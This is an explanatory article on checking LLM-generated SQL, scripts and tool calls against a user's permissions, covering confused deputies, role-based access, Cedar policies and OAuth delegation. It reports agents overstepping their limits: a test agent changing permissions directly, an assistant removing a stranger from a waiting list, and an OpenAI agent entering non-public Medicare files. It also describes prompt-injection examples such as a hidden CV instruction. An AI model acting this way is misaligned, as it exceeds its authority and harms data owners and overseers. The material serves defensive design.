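# Checking LLM-generated SQL, code and tool calls against a user's permissions before they run

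## What generated actions are and whose permissions apply

A generated action is text that a language model writes and another program then runs. It may be a query in SQL (the standard language for querying relational databases), a script, a shell command or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named function with stated arguments. Companies use generated actions to let staff query a database in ordinary language, automate office work, and write and test code. An agent is a program in which a model issues such actions over several steps.

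The application, rather than the model, executes generated actions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence: the application gives the model a list of tools, the model emits a call, the application executes it, and the result goes back to the model, where it can influence the next call. The paper cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026 for a single standard, the Model Context Protocol. A program can inspect each action after the model generates it and refuse it before it runs.

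The natural standard for checking a generated action is the user's authorisation scope, meaning the data the user may access and the operations they may perform. The task may narrow this scope further. In practice, the application often connects to the database under its own account, so the limit that applies is that account's permissions, which usually cover far more than the user's.

### One request, from question to rows

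Maya is an invented sales analyst for the north region of a company. Her employer gives its staff an assistant that answers questions from a database with two tables:

```
sales(sale_id, emp_id, region, amount)
employees(emp_id, department, salary)
```

The assistant also has a tool, `send_report(recipient, file)`, which sends a file to the specified recipient. Maya may read the sales rows for the north region, and she may read employee numbers and departments but not salaries. The assistant connects under a service account, an identity shared by all users of the application. This account can read everything in both tables.

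Maya asks who sold the most in the north. The application puts her question into a prompt together with a description of the tables, and the model returns this:

```sql
SELECT emp_id, SUM(amount) AS total
FROM sales
WHERE region = 'north'
GROUP BY emp_id
ORDER BY total DESC;
```

The application connects to the database as the service account and sends the query. The database parses the text, confirms that the service account may read `sales`, runs the query and returns one row per employee. The application gives those rows to the model, which turns them into a short answer that Maya reads.

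The application or the database could block the action at several points on this path. The application could reject Maya's question before it reaches the model, although the question doesn't reliably predict the SQL the model will generate. It could inspect the finished query before sending it to the database. The database could reject the query for insufficient privileges. After the query returns rows, the application could remove some of them before passing the rest to the model, or withhold the model's answer from Maya. These last two measures still help with a read-only query, but they come too late for `send_report` because the file has already been sent.

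Without the `WHERE` line, the query returns totals for every region, and the database runs it because it checks the service account's privileges. Vivek Vuppala, who builds enterprise AI products, explains in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* that companies end up with this setup because giving the agent a powerful shared account is the fast way to get a demonstration working. The problem appears later, when somebody asks why a person saw certain data and the log shows only the service account.

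### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a privileged program that acts for someone with fewer rights and uses its own rights to carry out that person's request. Hardy (1988) named the problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story he called nearly true from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff had given it a licence to write anywhere in that directory. The company's billing file was also in SYSX. When one user named the billing file for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

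Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found that none worked. The compiler could not reject file names in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It also could not reject everything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory. Banning the billing file by name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to add each new one to the list. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one a given write relied on.

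Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each identify a file and carry the permission to use it. A user without access to the billing file therefore has no such reference to pass to a program.

Maya's assistant has the same problem as the compiler. Its service account corresponds to the compiler's licence, the salary column corresponds to the billing file, and anyone who types into the chat window can make the request that combines them. The assistant's case is simpler in one respect, because the compiler properly used its own authority to write statistics, whereas a query on Maya's behalf never needs more than Maya's permissions. In Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google tells app developers that a model acting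 for a user should use that user's permissions, not a broader account belonging to the app. Following this rule means passing Maya's identity through to the permission check, which takes some engineering.

### Roles and least privilege

Someone also has to write down what Maya may do. The usual method is role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to roles and assigns people to those roles. *Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) set out the method at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it became an American industry standard in 2004, according to NIST. For example, a doctor can prescribe medicine but cannot pass that right on to a nurse, and a pharmacist can dispense medicine but not prescribe it. The method suits organisations in which the employer, not the employee, owns the data.

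Three rules define it. A user can carry out a transaction only while acting in some role; the role must be one that the user has authorisation to take on; and the transaction must be one that the role permits. If AR(s) is the role that user s is currently using, and TA(r) is the set of transactions that role r permits, the last rule reads:

exec(s, t) ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

An action must belong to the set to run, but an organisation can add further restrictions, such as a narrower task.

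A "transaction" here means a procedure together with the data it touches. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a bank teller who records deposits and a supervisor who enters corrections. Both need to read and write the same files, but they may run different procedures. Because designers build the data access into each procedure, the three rules do not need to test separately whether the user may touch a given file. A generated query is created only when Maya asks her question, so no designer has set or reviewed its data access in advance. A check on generated SQL therefore needs something like Ferraiolo and Kuhn's optional fourth rule, which tests whether a role may use a particular object in a particular mode, such as reading or writing.

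For Maya's role and the service account, the permissions on the data look like this:

| Data | Maya's role | Service account |
|---|---|---|
| `sales`, rows for the north region | read | read |
| `sales`, all other rows | none | read |
| `employees`: `emp_id`, `department` | read | read |
| `employees`: `salary` | none | read |

The right-hand column breaks the principle of least privilege. Ferraiolo and Kuhn state the principle for people: a user should have no more privilege than the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) had already applied it to programs as well. Removing unneeded permissions from the service account helps, but if the payroll staff use the same assistant, the account still needs access to the salary column. A shared account needs at least the combined permissions of everyone it serves, so something other than the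 account's permissions has to enforce the difference between Maya's access and the payroll staff's.

Least privilege also applies to individual tasks within a job. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is asked to summarise the issues in one engineering project but has a credential that can read many, so the server also accepts reads outside the task. Maya's own permissions can likewise be broader than a task requires. Her entitlement is everything she is allowed to do, and her task scope is the part of it needed to answer today's question.

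### The reference monitor

Permissions have no effect until a component checks each action against them. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) called the general idea a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to any data, program or device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that nobody can tamper with the mechanism, that the system always invokes it, and that it is small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know whether the first two conditions hold.

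Anderson applied the conditions to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended that confinement whenever it ran on a user's behalf, so the check did not always apply. Treating the whole operating system as the check did not work either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. He was more hopeful about database query systems, which he thought could be secure even on existing machines, provided that the check covered every reference to the database, users could do nothing except query, and the people who built the software were trustworthy. By that reasoning, Maya's SQL is easier to control than a script, which can do whatever its language allows.

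In a system like Maya's, the enforcement point is the component that every action must pass through and that can refuse to run it. An application that inspects SQL but forwards `send_report` calls unexamined doesn't qualify, because the check must run on every action. An instruction telling the model to leave salaries alone is weaker still, because other text in the same prompt can override it and no one can test a large language model completely. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, part of a list of security risks for applications built on language models, tells developers to put authorisation in the systems that receive the requests rather than leave the decision to the model.

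Measurements by Millstone and colleagues support that advice. They compared prompted agents with and without an enforcement layer between agent and tools, across four models and 3,621 trials, some of them under deliberate attack. In the main comparison, protected data reached the agent or its answer, or a forbidden change went through, in 57.6% of trials without the layer and 0.2% with it. The agents also fulfilled fewer requests with the layer, 60.9% compared with 79.1%. The exact figures may not carry over to other deployments, because the tests used mock versions of two business systems and the team works for Redpanda Data, which runs a production version of the layer. Still, the set-up alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop in violations.

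### How an action comes to exceed the scope

Sometimes a user asks for more than their permissions allow. Maya may want salaries next to sales figures without knowing that she isn't allowed to see salaries. If the model translates her request faithfully, the query it generates will exceed her permissions.

In other cases the request is fine, but the model errs or oversteps. It may drop the `WHERE` clause or add a column that nobody wanted. Vuppala saw a more serious case with a test agent whose job was to file requests for access to dashboards. A tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, without being attacked or told to do so, the agent skipped the request and tried to change the permissions directly.

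The remaining cause is prompt injection, in which the model treats text in the data it reads as instructions. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it. In Maya's case, the text might be in a customer's document that she asks the assistant to summarise, and the assistant might then call `send_report` with an address she has never seen.

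His title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which a web form passes an attacker's text to a database and the database executes it as part of a query. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that prompt injection has an equivalent fix, because a language model only predicts the next token (roughly, a word or part of a word) from everything before it and does not separate instructions from data. He calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and recommends fixed, non-LLM safeguards that limit what the system can do. His prediction may turn out wrong, but the safeguards would still be worth having, because a rule that keeps Maya's queries out of the salary column works the same whether a query came from her, from a model error or from a stranger's document. Millstone and colleagues make this a design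 principle, so their guarantees do not depend on identifying the cause.

What a check does depend on is the question it sets out to answer, and there are three candidates. Is the action well formed, so that it parses and names real tables, columns and functions? Is the user entitled to it? Did the user ask for it? The answers vary independently:

| Generated action | Well formed? | Is Maya entitled? | Did Maya ask? |
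|---|---|---|---|
| North totals, as she requested | yes | yes | yes |
| A query on a column that does not exist | no | n/a | n/a |
| Salaries beside sales, as she requested | yes | no | yes |
| Totals for all regions, when she asked for the north | yes | no | no |
| A list of departments, when she asked for north totals | yes | yes | no |
| North report to an address found in a customer's document | yes | depends on the sending rules | no |

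The database already checks whether a query is well formed, because it cannot run a malformed one. A program can decide by fixed rules whether the user is entitled to an action, provided it has a written policy and a reliable record of who is asking. It is much harder to decide whether Maya asked for the action, because the evidence is a sentence in English. If she types "send this to the team", she has clearly asked for a `send_report` call, but she has not named any recipients.

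## Deciding what must be stopped before it runs

Before an action runs, an application can check whether Maya is entitled to it and whether she requested it. It can also run the action, keep a record and check later. Checking everything in advance lowered the completion rate in the trials by Millstone and colleagues, so a company has to decide which actions are worth the delay and the occasional wrong refusal. This depends mainly on whether anyone can reverse the action and whether it shows data to someone who should not see it.

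### The order of events

Suppose Maya asks for salaries next to the north sales totals, and the model writes a query that joins the two tables. If nothing stops the query, events run in this order:

| Stage | What happens | What someone can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The model returns the SQL | Everything |
| Decision | The application or the database accepts the query | Everything, by refusing instead |
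| Execution | The database reads the salaries and assembles the rows | Whether the rows go any further |
| Disclosure | The rows reach the model, then Maya | Who else sees them |
| Log entry | The application stores the query, the user and the time | How much an investigator can find out |
| Alert | A monitoring program flags the salary column | How soon somebody acts |
| Response | An administrator closes the gap | Whether it happens again |

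If the application refuses the query at the decision stage, Maya never sees the salaries, whereas an alert reaches the administrator after she has seen them. A faster alert gives Maya, or another user who finds the same gap, less time to run a similar query, but it doesn't prevent the first disclosure. Writing the log entry before execution doesn't prevent it either, unless some component waits for the entry and can refuse the action.

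Monitoring prevents harm when an action is part of a long series. If an agent opens 10,000 customer records one at a time and an alert stops it after the fiftieth, the other 9,950 remain unopened.

Surapani and colleagues have the system decide whether to authorise a call when the agent attempts it, because the system can then consider the user's identity, the permission, the origin of the request's content and the policy together. They apply this to reads as well as writes. They also want people to be able to contest an action afterwards, so the system still needs a log even though it checks calls in advance.

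### Which actions are reversible

Nobody can undo a read once a person has seen the data. An employee who sees a colleague's salary will still know it after deleting the chat. A read-only database connection protects data from damage but doesn't keep it confidential.

A sent message is also hard to take back, because a copy is in someone else's mailbox. Some mail programs delay sending for a few seconds and some chat services let the sender delete a message, but neither feature helps once the recipient has read it.

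Database writes are more forgiving, because most databases support transactions, which are groups of changes that the database applies together or not at all. Suppose Maya's role also allowed her to correct the amounts of north sales. The application could run a correction like this:

```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE sales SET amount = 1200
WHERE sale_id = 1042;
-- inspect the change here
ROLLBACK;
```

`ROLLBACK` restores the old amount. If the application issues `COMMIT` instead, the change becomes permanent, and restoring the old amount requires a backup or a separate record of it. By then the company may have paid a bonus based on the wrong figure. A rollback also has no effect outside the database, so it can't recall an email the application sent in the meantime.

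An edit under version control is usually the easiest to reverse. Git, for example, keeps earlier versions of the files it tracks, so a developer can restore last week's version of a script in one step. But restoring the script does not undo anything the edited version did when it ran, such as emailing the wrong totals to customers overnight.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. A notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, described an AI assistant that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not put that customer back. Gym staff might have been able to, but having to ask another organisation to undo an action makes reversibility a weak reason to let it run.

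### The case for judging results afterwards

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people should often let a model's action run and then judge the outcome. They call this "post-facto validation", as opposed to "pre-facto validation", in which a person approves the code or call before it runs. Their main reason is that code is hard to understand, whereas a person can often see at once whether a result is right.

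Running first is risky, so they propose two safeguards. One is undo, which their software, GoEx, provides differently for each kind of action:

- For calls to web services, GoEx keeps a table of actions and their reversals. If the table has no entry, the model writes a reversal, and GoEx records whether it worked. The aim is that the model can be wrong at most once about each call. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the functions in it.
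- For databases, the model can write a reverse operation, which GoEx tries out on a small imitation of the database. Alternatively, GoEx holds the transaction open until the user confirms it. The open transaction guarantees a clean rollback but may make other users wait.
- For files, GoEx can use Git, and it confines the model to the directory that Git tracks.

The other safeguard is damage confinement, which limits the worst outcome when an action cannot be undone. A user might let an assistant read email but not send it. A user might also accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse the assistant any access to a bank account.

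Running an action first and reviewing it afterwards works well when the user can easily judge the result, the action can be fully undone, and nobody acts on the result before the review. Reformatting a spreadsheet or editing code on a separate branch meets those conditions. Blocking such actions in advance would cause more wrong refusals and prevent little harm.

Reviewing an action after it runs doesn't prevent disclosure. If Maya reviews the result of the salary query, the review itself shows her the salaries. Patil and colleagues mainly ask whether an action matched the user's intent, which the user is the right person to judge. But the user shouldn't be the one to judge whether they were entitled to the action, because permissions exist to limit what that user can do. Their example of undo, deleting a sent Slack message, has a similar weakness because anyone who read the message still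 knows what it said.

*GoEX* compares two ways of using a human reviewer. Code is hard to read, which is a good reason not to ask Maya to approve a page of SQL. It is a weaker reason not to use a program that extracts the table and column names from a query and compares them with a list, because the program doesn't have to work out what the query is for. Scripts are harder to check than SQL, even for a program, because a script may not compute the name of the file it opens until it runs.

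Patil and colleagues concede part of this. They say that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report, and their damage confinement is itself a restriction applied before the action. They also warn that feedback may arrive after other work has built on a mistake, so an undo becomes less useful the longer the review takes. They support their position with examples and working software, but not with a trial of how accurately people judge results, so we don't know how often the easier check is also the more reliable one.

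Two years later, OpenAI (2026) described running its coding agent, Codex, inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. Codex runs routine commands without interruption but stops for review before riskier ones. The network rules allow expected destinations, block some others and require approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI describes limits, approvals and logs but no undo mechanism, although much of Codex's work is on code, where changes are easiest to undo. The description gives no error rates, so it is evidence of how one developer sorts actions but not of how well the sorting works.

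### What a check cannot know in advance

Some facts don't exist until the action runs. Suppose Maya asks for the total sales in the region where sale 1042 took place:

```sql
SELECT SUM(amount)
FROM sales
WHERE region = (SELECT region FROM sales
                WHERE sale_id = 1042);
```

The application can't tell from the SQL whether that region is the north, but it can refuse the query or add its own filter for the north.

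The size of a result is another such fact. A request for "recent sales" might return forty rows or four hundred thousand. Databases can estimate the number beforehand, but the estimate can be far off. A large result may be legitimate, or it may mean that the model left out a condition.

Checking actions one at a time will also miss patterns across them. Maya might normally run three queries in a morning but run three hundred today, each one permitted. Several permitted answers can together reveal a forbidden one. Surapani and colleagues name the lack of limits on this kind of accumulation as one of the two main gaps in current authorisation for agents. An application can narrow the gap by keeping a running count for each user and consulting it before the next action.

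The policy can also contain mistakes. Suppose an administrator gave Maya's role access to the whole `employees` table when it held only employee numbers and departments, and someone later added a salary column. Every salary query from that role would pass the check, because the rule allows it. Testing may reveal the error before anybody exploits it. Otherwise, the company will probably learn of it from a log or a colleague's complaint.

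The log needs enough detail for investigators to work out why something happened. OpenAI points out that ordinary security logs record only that a process started or a file changed. Its Codex logs can add the user's prompt, the approval decisions, the results of tool calls and the network requests that the rules allowed or denied. When an alert arrives, a second AI system reads these records, and security staff review its analysis to separate harmless mistakes from activity that needs a response. OpenAI also checks how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts its engineers, because frequent interruptions can mean the rules are too strict. Maya's employer would need each entry to include her name as well as the service account's. It would also have to protect the log, because any query results it stores are another copy of the sensitive data.

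### Running a query and withholding its result

After a query runs, the application can check the rows before disclosing them. It can count them, look for values that resemble salaries, or compare each row's region with the regions Maya may see. For the query about sale 1042, it could have the database return the region with the total, and release the total only if the region is the north.

The application has to do this before the rows reach the model. Hiding the final answer from Maya is not enough, because a model that has read the salaries may repeat them in a later reply or write them into a file for `send_report`. If an outside company hosts the model, the data also leaves the employer's systems when the application sends it in a prompt.

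Withholding a query's result doesn't undo everything the query did. A slow query has already delayed other users. The rows may remain in a cache or an error log that support staff can read. If the query also changed data, the application can roll back the change only while the transaction is still open. Even the refusal can reveal information, because Maya learns that three rows matched if the message says the application withheld three rows.

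Query results also contain little evidence of where they came from. The average salary for each department comes back as a column of numbers under whatever heading the model chose, and a program given only those numbers can't reliably distinguish them from average sales. The query names the `salary` column, so withholding results works better alongside a check on the SQL than in place of one.

For writes, the open transaction in *GoEX* serves a similar purpose. The database has made the change, but the user can still reject it. Patil and colleagues also suggest that more services should offer a dry run, which previews a call's effect without running the call. A preview can disclose data, so the application should apply the user's read permissions to it.

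### How long detection took in the Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent accessed "both public and non-public files", according to the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the access to 18 June and reports that OpenAI learnt of it in August and notified the government on 10 September.

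The agent ran on an experimental model that did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had given it a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). When the agent had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of the service, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to anyone's medical records.

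Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give a more precise timeline. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the access at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in Universal Time). OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, at most 55 days later, and the company sent its email 29 days after that. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, found the email the following afternoon during a daily check of an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

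Better monitoring could have shortened the 55 days but not necessarily the 29. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not written to the agency. Detection may also have been slow in other incidents. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed sources who said OpenAI took a week to notice that its agent had broken into the technology company Hugging Face.

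The reported facts also changed during the investigation. OpenAI said in its email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but IT-Online's account of the company's later statement includes credentials among the items retrieved. Reconstructing events on this scale is also expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents.

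OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, apologises for the incident and for the company's response. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI has blocked live internet access in these research environments and supplies stored copies of web pages instead. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff, though we have only the company's word for this. Kwon told the inquiry that real-time monitoring had allowed OpenAI to alert the New South Wales government to another, later hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much faster than 84 days, but the monitoring did not prevent the hack.

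The case is evidence about delay, but it doesn't show whether a check on each command would have stopped the agent, because the public accounts don't describe the commands in enough detail to test a rule against them. The agent was also exploiting a weakness in another organisation's server, whereas Maya's assistant already has a working password for everything it might misuse.

### Sorting actions by what they can damage

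If a fixed rule forbids Maya from doing something, the application should refuse it even if the action is reversible, because someone has to notice a mistake before undoing it. The decision is harder when her permissions allow the action, or when the rules don't fully settle whether she may take it.

Asking Maya first makes sense when the action is hard to reverse and she can supply the missing fact, such as whom she meant by "the team". She can't approve her own access to salaries, since that decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the payroll data. The application should ask sparingly, because someone who confirms dozens of requests a day may stop reading them.

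An action can run under monitoring if it shows Maya only data she may see and changes only what the company can restore. Someone should test the undo before relying on it. For the write actions below, we assume that Maya has permission to correct north sales and edit the script that produces the weekly report.

| Action | Reversible? | Discloses data? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query for colleagues' salaries | no | yes, beyond Maya's entitlement | block first |
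| Query for north sales totals | no | only data Maya may read | run and monitor |
| `send_report` to an address found in a customer's document | no | yes, possibly to a stranger | block first |
| `send_report` to "the team" | no | yes, to people Maya can name | ask first |
| Correction to a north sale in an open transaction | yes | no | run and monitor |
| Commit of that correction | partly, once others use the figure | no | ask first |
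| Deletion of sales rows without a backup | no | no | block first |
| Edit to the report script under version control | yes, until the script runs | no | run and monitor |
| Running the edited script, which emails the report | no | yes, to everyone on the mailing list | ask first |

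## Defining the user's scope and placing the check

To block the salary query, the application has to identify Maya as the user, look up her role, which excludes salaries, and check every query before it reaches the database.

### Taking the identity from the session

Maya signs in through her employer's login service before she types anything. The service gives the application a signed token containing her user ID, and the application verifies the signature and checks that the token hasn't expired. Only this token should determine whose permissions apply, because anyone can type "I work in payroll" into a prompt, and a document the model has read can influence the model's output.

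The employer should define the query tool as `run_query(sql)`, and the application should attach Maya's ID from the session after the model has produced the call. If the tool were defined as `run_query(user_id, sql)`, the model would fill in both arguments and might supply the payroll manager's ID. Employees often have different account names in different systems, so Vuppala's design in Biometric Update also uses a trusted link that maps the signed-in user to her account in the target application.

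The agent needs a reliable identity too. Millstone and colleagues have the platform attach it to each call, outside the arguments that the agent writes. Otherwise, an agent with extra restrictions could escape them by omitting its identity.

### Intersecting three sets of permissions

The effective authority for a request is the intersection of what the assistant may do (A), what the user may do (U) and what the task needs (T). As before, assume that Maya has permission to correct north sales, and that both she and the assistant may send reports. When she asks who sold the most in the north, the sets are:

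- A = {read north sales, read other sales, read departments, read salaries, send reports}
- U = {read north sales, read departments, correct north sales, send reports}
- T = {read north sales}

A ∩ U ∩ T = {read north sales}

Maya can correct a sale herself, but the assistant can't do it for her because its database account is read-only. That account can read salaries, which Maya isn't allowed to see. Maya and the assistant may both send reports, but her question doesn't require one, so the application should refuse any `send_report` call the model makes while answering it.

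If Maya asks what the top seller earns, T also includes reading salaries. The intersection stays the same because U does not include it.

T has to come from the wording of Maya's question. A model could translate the question into permissions, but Surapani and colleagues point out that the model would then be helping to set its own limits, and a manipulated prompt could widen them. As an alternative, they discuss templates that somebody approves in advance for common tasks, such as questions about regional sales. Templates are easier to verify but less flexible. Even if T is far too broad, the assistant can't go beyond A ∩ U. It could send a report that Maya never asked for, but it couldn't show her salaries.

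Millstone and colleagues apply the same principle to the policy. The data's owner writes rules that set the maximum access, and rules for a particular agent can only reduce it. They prove that this holds in their formal model under stated conditions, regardless of the order in which rules match. The proof can't show whether the owner chose the right maximum.

### Writing the scope as a default-deny policy

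A default-deny policy refuses any request that no rule permits. The rules below are in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project, could express the same rules. In this example, a validator has already extracted the tables, columns and region from the SQL.

```cedar
permit (
  principal in Role::"north_analyst",
  action == Action::"read",
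  resource == Table::"sales"
)
when { context.region == "north" };

permit (
  principal in Role::"north_analyst",
  action == Action::"read",
  resource == Table::"employees"
)
when {
  ["emp_id", "department"].containsAll(context.columns)
};
```

The principal is the user, the resource is the table, and the context holds the other facts about the query. Suppose the model writes a query that joins north sales to salaries. The application submits one authorisation request for each table:

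| | Request for `sales` | Request for `employees` |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Maya, a north analyst | Maya, a north analyst |
| Action | read | read |
| Context | region: north | columns: `emp_id`, `salary` |
| Matching rule | the `sales` rule | none |
| Decision | allow | deny |

The application refuses the whole query because one of its tables failed the check. Neither rule mentions salaries, so the application denies access to them by default. Listing the permitted columns by name also keeps Maya out of any sensitive column that someone adds later.

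Cedar also has `forbid` rules, which override any `permit`. The employer could forbid salary reads for everyone outside payroll, so that a careless `permit` elsewhere wouldn't expose salaries. Payroll staff would still need a `permit` to read them. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that an exception to a `forbid` only stops that rule from applying and doesn't grant access.

Cedar has no loops, which makes its rules easier for software to analyse. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by Hadarean and Tristan, describes a tool that finds rules that can never apply, finds rules that conflict, and compares two versions of a policy. In their example, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An administrator then narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule permits a discount on an order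 of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the change looks like an extra restriction. The tool reports the new version as more permissive, but a person still has to decide whether the company wants that.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

The rules above depend on Maya's role. Roles are simple to administer, but they multiply quickly. A company with twelve regions and four kinds of analyst could need 48 roles if access depends on both.

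Attribute-based access control compares facts about the user, the data and the circumstances. One condition, `context.region == principal.region`, could replace the separate regional rules. This works only if the attributes are trustworthy, so Maya's region should come from the staff directory and the query's region from a validator. Surapani and colleagues warn that if the system can't reliably supply an attribute, such as the purpose of a request, the rule will either refuse too many requests or rely on a value written by the model it is supposed to control.

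Relationship-based access control decides access by following links between people and objects. Google's Zanzibar system, the best-known example, stores facts such as "Maya is a member of the north team" and "the north team can view this folder". If a report is in the folder, the system can determine that Maya may read it. Sharing is easier to express this way than with roles, because each document can have its own readers. A rule that depends on the time of day or the amount of a refund needs attributes as well.

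Surapani and colleagues recommend combining the three models, with roles for broad entitlements, attributes for the circumstances of a call and relationships for sharing.

### What OAuth tokens carry

The resource must also identify who is making the request. OAuth is a family of standards that let an application access a service on a user's behalf with a token instead of the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693) defines how an application trades one token for another. The application sends a subject token, which identifies the person it is acting for, and may add an actor token, which identifies the application. It can also name the target service and the scope it is requesting.

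Maya's assistant could exchange her login token for one that works only with the sales service. If the login service uses delegation, the new token names Maya as the subject and the assistant as the actor. If it uses impersonation, the sales service can't distinguish the assistant from Maya. Delegation produces a better log and lets the service apply the assistant's limits as well as Maya's.

The standard lets the login service decide whether to issue a token naming both parties. It also doesn't tie the old token closely to the new one, so cancelling Maya's login token doesn't necessarily cancel the token for the sales service. McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications represent delegated actors inconsistently across token types. His proposed fix is an individual draft, not an adopted standard.

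Ordinary OAuth scopes are short labels such as `sales.read`. Rich authorisation requests, defined in the IETF's *RFC 9396* (2023), can be more specific:

```json
{
  "type": "sales_data",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "datatypes": ["sales"],
  "identifier": "north"
}
```

A request covers every combination of the values in an object. If Maya's assistant listed `read` and `correct` as actions and `sales` and `employees` as data types, it would be requesting permission to correct employee records too. Using two separate objects avoids this.

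Neither standard determines what Maya may delegate, and both rely on the resource to enforce the result. The sales service defines what `north` means and must filter the rows accordingly. If it only checks that the token is valid, Maya can still receive every region's sales.

### Where to put the check

An instruction in the prompt lets the model consider the whole conversation, but it can't enforce the user's permissions. A check closer to the data is harder to bypass but usually has less information about the task.

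| Placement | What it can see | What can go around it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The conversation and retrieved text | Other text in the prompt, or a model error |
| Agent's code | The proposed call, earlier steps and, if recorded, provenance | Another program or sub-agent that calls the tool directly |
| Gateway | The user's token, tool name and arguments | A direct connection to the resource |
| Database or API | The actual operation, the data and current permissions | A broader account, or a copy of the data elsewhere |

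A check in the agent's code can use rules stored elsewhere. A demonstration on HackerNoon modifies the agent framework OpenClaw to pause before each tool call and request a decision from a separate Cedar service. OpenClaw still has to enforce that decision, so tool calls made outside OpenClaw go unchecked. A company could instead write the rules into each tool, but it would then have to audit them in many places.

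Surapani and colleagues work through a case that shows why checking in one place is not enough. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise her week, and one meeting invitation contains a request to email her salary information to an outside address. A check in the agent's code can block the email because it has access to the source of the request, but a sub-agent might call the email tool by a route that bypasses the check. That call would still pass through a gateway in front of the email service, but the gateway receives only a valid token and an outside recipient, so it has to either block all outside emails or allow this one.

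They therefore recommend several layers. For Maya, a check in the agent's code could compare each action with her request, a gateway could control which tools she may use, and the database could limit which rows and columns she can access.

### Cedar rules in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is a set of AWS services for running agents. Its Policy feature, which checks tool calls against Cedar rules, became generally available in March 2026, as announced in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent sends its calls to a gateway, which forwards them to the tools. AWS's *Policy Overview* describes how the gateway turns each call into a Cedar request:

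- The principal is the user ID in the signed token, with other facts from the token, such as a role, attached as tags.
- The action is the name of the tool.
- The resource is the gateway itself.
- The context contains the tool's arguments.

In AWS's example, a user called `refund-agent` may process refunds of less than $500. The username comes from the token, which the model can't change. The model supplies the refund amount, but the rule limits it. If no rule matches, the gateway denies the call by default and returns an error saying so.

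According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the resource in a rule must be a gateway, so Maya's `sales` and `employees` tables can't be the resource. If her assistant's only tool is `run_query(sql)`, the policy receives the query as a single string. Cedar can match text with wildcards but can't parse SQL, so this rule can control who runs queries but can't reliably control which columns those queries read. A narrower tool, such as `sales_totals(region)`, would let the gateway compare the requested region with the one in Maya's token.

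A company can also add an interceptor, a program that modifies requests before the Cedar check. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes one that replaces the user's token with credentials limited to one customer organisation and adds context for the rules. The gateway checks the modified request and calls the tool with that same version. If the interceptor ran after the check, it could change a request that the policy had already approved.

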